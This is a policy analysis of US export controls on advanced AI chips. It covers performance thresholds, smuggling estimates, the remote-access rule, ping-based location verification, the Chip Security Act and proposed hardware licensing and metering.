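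Food safety is one example. US meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that could not reliably detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the points at which contamination could be controlled, set a limit for each, monitor it and keep extensive records. Inspectors could then review the processors' plans and records and take their own samples.

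Frontier AI safety resembles the meat plant before 1996. Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will help to cause a disaster, and developers' methods change quickly. California's SB 53 is therefore management-based, requiring developers to write a safety framework and follow it. In that respect it is stricter than a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals that Coglianese and Lazer describe, which required firms to write plans but not to carry them out. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such strategies were unlikely to produce large or reliable enough results to be the mainstay of environmental protection. There is no obvious reason to expect more from them in AI.

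An engineered constraint can serve any of these approaches. A required location check prescribes the means, while the EU's nudification ban mostly prescribes a result. An audit log can make management-based regulation more credible by letting an outsider compare what a developer planned with what its systems did.

Regulators have a practical reason to prefer devices, which are easier to check than behavior. Shavell observes that an inspector can confirm in minutes that a hotel has sprinklers, whereas checking that guests always use barbecue grills safely would require constant monitoring. But this can also lead regulators to require whatever is easy to inspect, even if it has little to do with the danger.

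### Six conditions for an engineered constraint

Together, these arguments suggest six conditions under which an engineered constraint is likely to do better than a conduct standard.

1. *A chokepoint exists.* When a few firms make a product, officials can supervise those firms instead of thousands of buyers, and buyers cannot easily find a version without the mechanism. The rented chips in the worked example show what happens when there is another way through. A mandate can also weaken its own chokepoint if, as CSIS fears, customers turn to foreign suppliers that they consider more neutral.

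2. *The measured property tracks the harm.* It has to keep doing so after people learn what the government is measuring. Fuel passes this test as a measure of carbon dioxide, and a chip's location passes it only in part.

3. *Defeating the mechanism costs most targets more than it gains them.* In the notation above, c + p′ × F must exceed G for most of the people the mechanism is meant to stop. The relevant cost is the one that applies after somebody has published a method or started selling a tool. "Most" is enough when many small offenders cause the harm between them. It is not enough when one determined government could cause all of it.

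4. *Errors are tolerable and correctable.* This depends on the error rate, on how rare real offenders are and on what follows an alert. An owner whose chips stop working by mistake needs somebody to call who can restart them the same day.

5. *The mechanism can be updated in time.* Software can change in days. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, according to CSIS, while an early version of the Chip Security Act would have required location verification within six months. A mandate that needs new hardware must therefore anticipate the technology of several years ahead.

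6. *Someone acts on what it reports.* A mechanism that reveals or records conduct has no effect on a firm that expects nobody to look. One that blocks conduct needs less follow-up.

A mechanism that only partly meets one of these conditions may still work better than a conduct standard, and it should be compared with that standard as officials actually enforce it. For example, a location check that misses half of all smuggled chips would fall well short of a perfect inspection system, but it would still be much better than a signed promise from the buyer.

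Failing the second condition is harder to make up for than failing the others. Better security can make attacks harder, and a larger budget can pay for more investigators, but neither will help if the mechanism measures the wrong thing. Both may even make matters worse by persuading officials that the problem is under control.

### Can a mechanism replace an institution?

CSIS objects that "hardware mandates cannot replace intelligence-driven enforcement". It argues that BIS, the US export-control office, lacks the staff, tools and international reach to follow chips through complex supply chains, and that chip-level features would not fix this. It favors more investigators, officers posted to the countries smugglers route chips through, and better supply-chain analysis instead. It also notes that location checks would depend on a network of trusted servers that does not yet exist.

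The worked example supports much of this objection. The location check raised the chance of conviction from 10% to 20%, but only because officials pursued the alerts. If they had time for only half of them, the chance might rise only to 15%. The expected penalty would then be $6 million. With the $3 million cost of defeating the check, smuggling would cost the firm $9 million and bring in $10 million, so the same hardware would no longer deter it. Courts must also impose the penalty, because a higher chance of detection would not deter the firm without one.

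The objection is weaker as an argument against building the mechanism at all. A location check would still need upkeep and investigators, but the investigators could start with a list of suspicious chips instead of searching warehouses at random. At the prices CSIS gives, the servers might cost less than the extra investigators needed to find the same number of missing chips, although nobody has yet measured this.

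If a government's enforcement agency is short of staff, a mechanism that only reports possible smuggling will produce alerts that the agency cannot follow up. A mechanism that blocks use automatically will depend less on investigators, but it will sometimes block honest owners by mistake, and the agency may also lack the staff to hear their appeals.

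## Have limits on exported AI chips held?

US export controls on AI chips combine a built-in limit with ordinary enforcement. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted exports of chips above a performance threshold, and Nvidia has responded by making slower versions for Chinese customers. These chips stay slow no matter what their owners declare, so officials have less need to monitor who uses them. Keeping faster chips out of China still depends on buyers' declarations, investigators and prosecutors.

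### How the rules define a restricted chip

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached two limits at once. The first was an arithmetic score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip until late 2022, does 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for the chip's links to other chips. These links matter because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

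Nvidia therefore had to reduce only its chips' link speed. It cut the A100's from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800, and it slowed the newer H100's links to make the H800. Both modified chips kept the full arithmetic speed that AI work needs.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) amended the definition. It dropped link speed, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a chip. This made it illegal to sell the A800 and H800 to China without a licence. The bureau also added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this second test, a company could have split one banned chip into several small ones that each fell below the limit. A lower tier covered data-centre chips with a score of 2,400 and at least a modest density, or a score of 1,600 and a density of 3.2.

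The H20, which Nvidia started shipping in February 2024, scores 2,368, just over 1% below the 2,400 limit, and has a density of about 2.9.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | About 2,000 | Allowed from late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted since October 2022 |
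| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Allowed from late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Allowed from February 2024 to April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case by case since January 2026 |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, estimates that the A800 and H800 together brought in about 20% of Nvidia's AI-chip revenue while they were legal, and the H20 about 13%.

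Nvidia complied exactly with each definition. A chip that falls just under a limit doesn't mean the rule has failed if the limit is in the right place, but the 2022 limit was not. It forced Nvidia to reduce only one property of the H800, the speed of the links between chips, and engineers could work around that. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model that made it famous, on 2,048 H800s and wrote its own software to make better use of the slower links.

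The 2023 definition set much tighter limits on arithmetic speed but did not limit memory speed. Running a trained model, known as inference, often depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory than on how fast it can calculate, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The H20 was therefore poor for training but rather good for inference. In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export it too. It lifted that restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

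### The H200 and Beijing's own limits

In January 2026 the United States loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials now judge each licence application for these chips separately. The H200 qualifies for this review, although its score is more than three times the 4,800 limit. The revision also added memory speed to the test, but the H200 is well below the threshold.

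The conditions vary in how hard they are to fake. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. But after delivery, BIS relies on the buyer to screen its own users and keep out banned ones. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes these conditions as difficult to audit once the chips are in China. Owners can redirect chips after import, and shell companies can hide who benefits.

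In July, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing approved the first deliveries in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

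Sales then rose and stopped within months. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. China wants its companies to depend less on US technology, even though they are short of computing power.

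### How many chips leaked?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. It estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

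Epoch reached this figure by combining separate estimates of how many chips left legal supply chains and how many Chinese dealers sold.

To estimate diversion, Epoch collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. It reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

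Epoch estimated resales by multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured it for chips. Two cases also account for roughly nine-tenths of the total in Epoch's list of allegations, Super Micro with about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Singaporean company Megaspeed with about 111,000. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

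*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's figure for the same year is similar, at 169,000, but the two estimates are not independent. Epoch borrowed the structure of its resale model and several of its assumptions from CNAS, so any mistake in those assumptions would affect both.

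Customs data provides a check that depends less on indictments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Customs records can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and the servers may not contain restricted chips. At the prices in the Super Micro case, though, the whole gap would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents, so the lower half of Epoch's range looks plausible.

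C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found much smaller quantities because it counted only chips named in documents. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The third route it describes is opaque corporate ownership, and its example is Megaspeed. C4ADS confirms that these routes exist and that some buyers have ties to China's defence industry, but its counts are far too small to test Epoch's total.

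Even at the low end of Epoch's range, smugglers supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power. By that measure, exporters and buyers have complied poorly with the controls on the faster chips.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed buys Nvidia hardware and rents out computing power, including to Chinese companies, from data centres in Southeast Asia. Press investigations found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch based its figure for Megaspeed on the difference of 50,000 chips.

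A missing chip may be in storage, in transit or at a site that the inspectors did not visit, rather than in China. But the gap is large, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he said Megaspeed seemed to "not want us to look at some of the boxes".

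At the same hearing, Huang told the committee's chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him over earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion to China. Huang replied that the statements were not a lie and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

In his written testimony, Jensen Huang says that Nvidia will keep investigating Megaspeed, and that he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The claim about sales concerns what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if many of its chips reached China. Huang also writes that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and points to new Nvidia software that helps detect where chips are.

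The admission matters mainly because it came from Nvidia's chief executive, since prosecutors had already alleged the same thing in detail. Nvidia has better sales records than any outside researcher and a strong commercial reason to play down smuggling. But Huang did not estimate how many chips were smuggled, so his testimony does not narrow Epoch's range.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

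A Chinese company can also use banned chips without importing any. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Tang and Tran call remote access through cloud companies the easiest route for buyers who cannot import the hardware.

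Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes rental because export controls generally allowed it at the time. The amount of rented computing power is harder to establish. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that leading Chinese models show signs of training on Blackwell chips, the banned generation after the H100 and H200. It quoted an export lawyer who thought this may have happened outside China. It also cited a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that new limits on rental could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. The forecast covers more than rental, but it suggests rental may have been a bigger channel than smuggling.

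The limits took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the customer is American.

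"Significant" means a combined performance score above 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

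A developer might still divide its work among unrelated operators. Tang and Tran report that, according to several experts, if a developer could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, officials might have to set the threshold at a tenth of the size of the job they want to catch. A lower threshold would mean more monitoring of lawful users, such as universities and start-ups. But chips in distant buildings exchange data slowly, so a threshold of 760 H100s probably makes large training runs much harder to arrange.

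The rented chips run at full speed, unlike the H20. The rule closes a legal gap by regulating conduct, so it will need the same kind of policing as the ban on smuggling. It depends on data centres finding out who owns their customers and on officials checking the answers. A customer can evade the rule by hiding its ownership behind a shell company.

### Investigators and informants

BIS has a small budget for enforcing these limits. In mid-2025, CNAS put the whole bureau's budget at $191 million a year, with about $55 million going to enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made about $140 million in profit. The White House had asked Congress to raise the bureau's budget to $313 million.

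BIS has to divide its attention between licensing and enforcement. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the November rule, but BIS must now handle the extra licence applications.

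Paying people to report illegal exports is one remedy that needs no change to the chips. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to do this, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) describes the terms. An informant whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to open a formal investigation into any credible report within 60 days, and the law would protect informants from retaliation. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed House approval.

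Smuggling on this scale requires many people to order the servers, repack them and forge the papers. Any of them could reveal what an inspector would miss, and a reward of several million dollars might persuade them to do so. The model for such rewards is a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. CNAS calculates from those rewards that the programme helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties.

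The bill has weaknesses. It provides no new money, so BIS would have to meet the 60-day deadline with existing staff until fines came in. Rewards also depend on collecting a fine, so informants would probably be most useful against large sellers and distributors with money to lose. Those are also the companies best placed to stop diversion early.

### Has the limit slowed China?

Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's AI computing power, but they are a small part of the world's. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate for smuggling gives about 1.9 million, less than a tenth of the world total. With the highest estimate, China's share would be about 13%. Epoch's more recent customs data shows that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States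 and about 10% in China.

Chinese factories have not made up for the restricted imports. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI-chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch also estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Prices also suggest that the limit has been costly for Chinese buyers. By Epoch's estimates, an H20 cost about $12,000 in 2024 and an H100 about $28,000. The H20 does only 15% as much arithmetic, so a Chinese company that bought legally paid around $80,000 for the computing power of one H100, nearly three times the normal price. Smuggled chips sold for up to about twice the manufacturer's price, so for training, a smuggled H100 was cheaper than the equivalent in legal H20s. This helps explain why smuggling flourished after the 2023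 rule.

Some price evidence, however, suggests that China did not have a severe chip shortage in September 2024. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from that month that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Part of the reason may be that Chinese companies had legally bought H800s for about the price of an H100.

Developers themselves describe a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading US systems because it had used less training compute. A developer has some reason to blame its shortcomings on a lack of chips, but also a reason to reassure customers and investors that it can manage without them.

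The controls have therefore slowed the growth of China's computing power considerably, despite large-scale smuggling. How much they have delayed Chinese AI is less certain, because developers can partly make up for fewer chips with better methods, and the chips they rent abroad are not counted in China's total. Washington's rules are also no longer the only limit, since Beijing has kept out the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong. Those chips have about as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

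## Can the chips themselves report or enforce a rule?

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already help show roughly where they are. Chips that stop working for the wrong owner, or block certain jobs, would offer stronger protection but would probably need new hardware and years of development.

### How to time a chip

Ping-based location verification combines an identity check with a stopwatch. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key that it uses to sign messages. Whoever runs the check holds a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. A check has four steps:

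1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that the right chip signed.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Nobody can prepare an answer in advance because the number is random, and no other machine can produce the answer without the key.

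A signal in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d between landmark and chip, in kilometres, is therefore limited:

d ≤ 100 × t

A ten-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres if the signal travels through fibre. If a smuggler might have a radio link or another route faster than fibre, a cautious regulator would use the looser limit of 1,500 kilometres, which is based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

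Suppose a company has a licence to install a chip in Singapore, where there is also a landmark. Even if the chip is only a few kilometres from the landmark, routers and signing take time, so its reply might arrive after two milliseconds. If the company moves the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply will take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, and it would take 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

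| Reply time at the Singapore landmark | Chip is within | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | It is in or near Singapore, perhaps in southern Malaysia or on a nearby Indonesian island |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | It is in South-East Asia and not in mainland China |
| 26 milliseconds | 2,600 km | It could be in Singapore or Shenzhen |

A regulator who accepted only replies that arrived within ten milliseconds would reject every reply from Shenzhen. The chip's owner could use a computer in Singapore to forward the regulator's message, but the message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip look further away than it is, but can't make it look closer.

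This makes the test one-sided. A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one may only mean network congestion. A smuggled chip will probably not reply at all. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that smuggling typically happens in transit, and a chip in a crate cannot reply. To notice that a chip never came online, officials would need a list of every exported chip and the date by which each should have checked in.

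Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie inside all of their circles. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is closer than that to central Singapore. A ping can therefore help enforce a ban on exports to China, but not a licence that names a particular building.

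Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

### Why CSET wants inspectors too

In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a detailed assessment of these methods, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. They compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation: satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and pings. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that every other method fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

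The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips inspections and pings would each find per dollar. Inspections never found more than pings. The result therefore holds across all the prices and smuggling rates they tried, but it still depends on the assumptions shared by every scenario, and nobody has yet run a ping system large enough to test those.

CSET calls the overall cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". An earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, was more optimistic. *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that a software-only version looked feasible and relatively cheap. Its estimate of the cost of running the landmarks, as reported by Transformer, matches CSIS's range. Landmarks might cost even less, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers from an ordinary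 Google cloud service.

CSET therefore recommends pings for routine checks and inspectors to follow up leads. The two methods also have different weaknesses. A replica server might fool an inspector, but it would not pass the ping test. A smuggler who had copied a chip's key onto another machine might pass the ping test, but an inspector could still find that the chip was missing.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that somebody with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. These results are promising, but they are weak evidence of how well the method would work across hundreds of thousands of ageing chips, some of them held by people trying to deceive the system.

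CSET says the shortcomings of location verification are significant and have received too little attention. One is that a ping cannot show who is using a chip, as with the rented chips in the worked example.

Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes further and argues that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale". This overstates the problem for pings, because export enforcement does not need real-time tracking. A data centre takes weeks to move, so requiring a successful check every few days would probably reveal that it had gone.

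### Who should run the checks?

CSET advises BIS to start by letting each company choose any method that meets the four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could require one approach or keep the choice open. CSET found only two methods that qualify, which limits the choice, though companies could still try different versions of the ping.

It also recommends that a single body should know where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. AI chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a user. If each company were responsible only for its own customer, a chip could disappear after the second sale and no one would have a duty to report it.

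BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party could be in charge. CSET prefers to have a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest, because a chip designer that reports its own customers may lose their business.

Some supporters of mandatory checks describe a much less centralised system. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm tells critics of the Chip Security Act that location data "stays with companies unless there's a problem to report". That would protect customers' privacy better, but BIS would have to rely on companies to report their own customers. Recent versions of the bill also don't guarantee this arrangement, because they would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user.

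### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House. Huizenga has since tried twice to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the proposal changed between the two attempts. The first was a discussion draft from August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025). The second, from June 2026, was *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

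| | August 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What a mechanism must do | Permit location verification | Enable reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |
| Deadline | One year | One year, after a study due within 210 days |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The final rule may require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
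| Later improvements | Commerce must require any that it identifies | Commerce may require them |
| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days | 30 days |

The 2026 text is weaker in most respects. The Commerce Department would have to follow its own study, so a sceptical study could produce an undemanding rule. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", according to Rehman, but the June text requires it only as far as the study's recommendations allow.

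The new approach to reporting could be stronger, though. Under the 2025 draft, a company would have had to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong, which gave it a reason not to look. The 2026 text would let BIS require a report whenever a check fails, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. This trigger is much more useful because a smuggled chip will often not respond to a check.

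Both versions also keep on-site audits and signed company statements as alternatives to pings. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for the visit.

The bill's supporters often cite its clause on kill switches and geofencing, which appears in both texts. Under this clause, the Act would not oblige the Commerce Department to require such mechanisms, but it would not prohibit them or change the department's other export-control powers. The 2026 text treats location checks that need physical changes to a chip the same way, which in practice favours software and firmware.

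In July 2026 congressional leaders moved to put three chip measures into the defence bill, and Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration in November. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the chairman's approval was the last the package needed and that congressional leaders might release the text within days. The Act is therefore closer than ever to becoming law, but the final wording may differ from the June text.

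R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* objects that using the defence bill inhibits debate on a new kind of export control.

### "Potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff said otherwise in private, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", although Nvidia never put that in writing. The company did not respond to MIT Technology Review's requests to confirm it.

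Foster wants his bill to pass, so his recollection alone should not settle the matter. But Nvidia's own products support his account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places, so it relies on some of the same information as a ping system.

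The claim that tracking is infeasible is hard to defend when Nvidia is making it a condition for customers. The association has a better case for calling tracking "untested". Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which may be fewer than a single neocloud, Megaspeed, imported. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

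Older chips may also be a problem. Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report about itself. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says it supports this only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. But Transformer reported that the successful H100 demonstration used a similar ability to prove a chip's identity, so the obstacle for H100s may lie more in Nvidia's software than in the chips. This distinction matters little for chips that have already reached China, because their owners have no reason to install an update that would expose them.

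Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The system therefore relies on customers' cooperation, and Nvidia both wrote the software and sells the chips. This falls short of the independent arrangement that CSET recommends. No law obliges Nvidia to have the requirement, so it could also relax it at any time. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive was due to answer senators' questions about smuggling.

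Still, the decision makes a mandate easier to design. BIS could study how many of the 100,000 chips fail to report in an ordinary month and why, which would give it data on false alarms instead of guesses. It could then require every chip designer to meet a standard for independent checks.

### Licences, meters and refusals

A location check does not stop a chip from working, wherever the chip is. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed three stronger mechanisms that would control or record how owners use a chip.

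With expiring licences, a chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid digital licence. The authority in charge would issue each licence as a short signed file naming the chip and stating how much work it may do. The chip would check the signature and count down the allowance. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until it received a new file. The owner could deliver the file by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

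A licence that allows a chip to perform a set number of operations would avoid the need for a clock that the owner cannot tamper with. A licence for 10^21 operations would last about 30 days on an H100 running at 40% of its top speed.

An expiring licence also cuts the smuggler's gain (G in the earlier inequality), which a location check does not. If a chip has a useful life of four years and its licence lasts a month, a smuggler who cannot renew the licence gets at most about 2% of the chip's lifetime work. The authority would not have to find the chip. It could also stop renewing the licence of a lawful buyer who later broke the conditions of sale, which BIS cannot do with an H200 already in China.

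Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence, so there is a precedent for licensing functions on a chip. An export control that worked this way would face much more determined opponents. It would also create a new risk, because anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license any chip. Other countries might not trust an authority that could switch off their computers.

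With **compute metering**, a chip would keep a signed record of how much work it had done, perhaps with some information about the kind of work. A regulator could add up the records from many chips and compare the total with what a developer had declared. Unlike a ping, metering would apply to rented chips, since the meter would run no matter who was using them.

A count of a chip's operations does not show whether the chip was training a model or running one. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 33,000 H100s for three months at 40% of top speed, but the same chips could do as many operations answering customers' questions. A meter would therefore need other clues, such as how much data the chips exchange, which is usually much more during a large training run. Newer training methods make this difference less clear because they involve running the model many times and learning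 from the results. A meter would also have to be linked to a customer's real identity, which depends on the cloud company's records and not on the chip.

The most ambitious designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would make hardware refuse unapproved work. A secure processor beside the AI chip, in a casing that resists tampering or reveals it, would check each job against signed rules. One rule might stop a chip from joining a cluster above a certain size without a permit. "Flexible" means that the authority could change the rules without replacing the hardware, whereas the slower links Nvidia built into the H800 are permanent.

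A limit on cluster size is easier to enforce than a ban on dangerous work, because a processor can count connections but cannot readily determine what a model is for. Nvidia tried limiting a particular kind of work in 2021, with discouraging results. To keep graphics cards available for gamers, it sold cards that ran at about half speed when they detected the calculations for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 outsiders had software that restored full mining speed. Limiting particular AI work would probably be harder, because Ethereum mining is a single, recognisable calculation, whereas developers constantly change how they train AI models.

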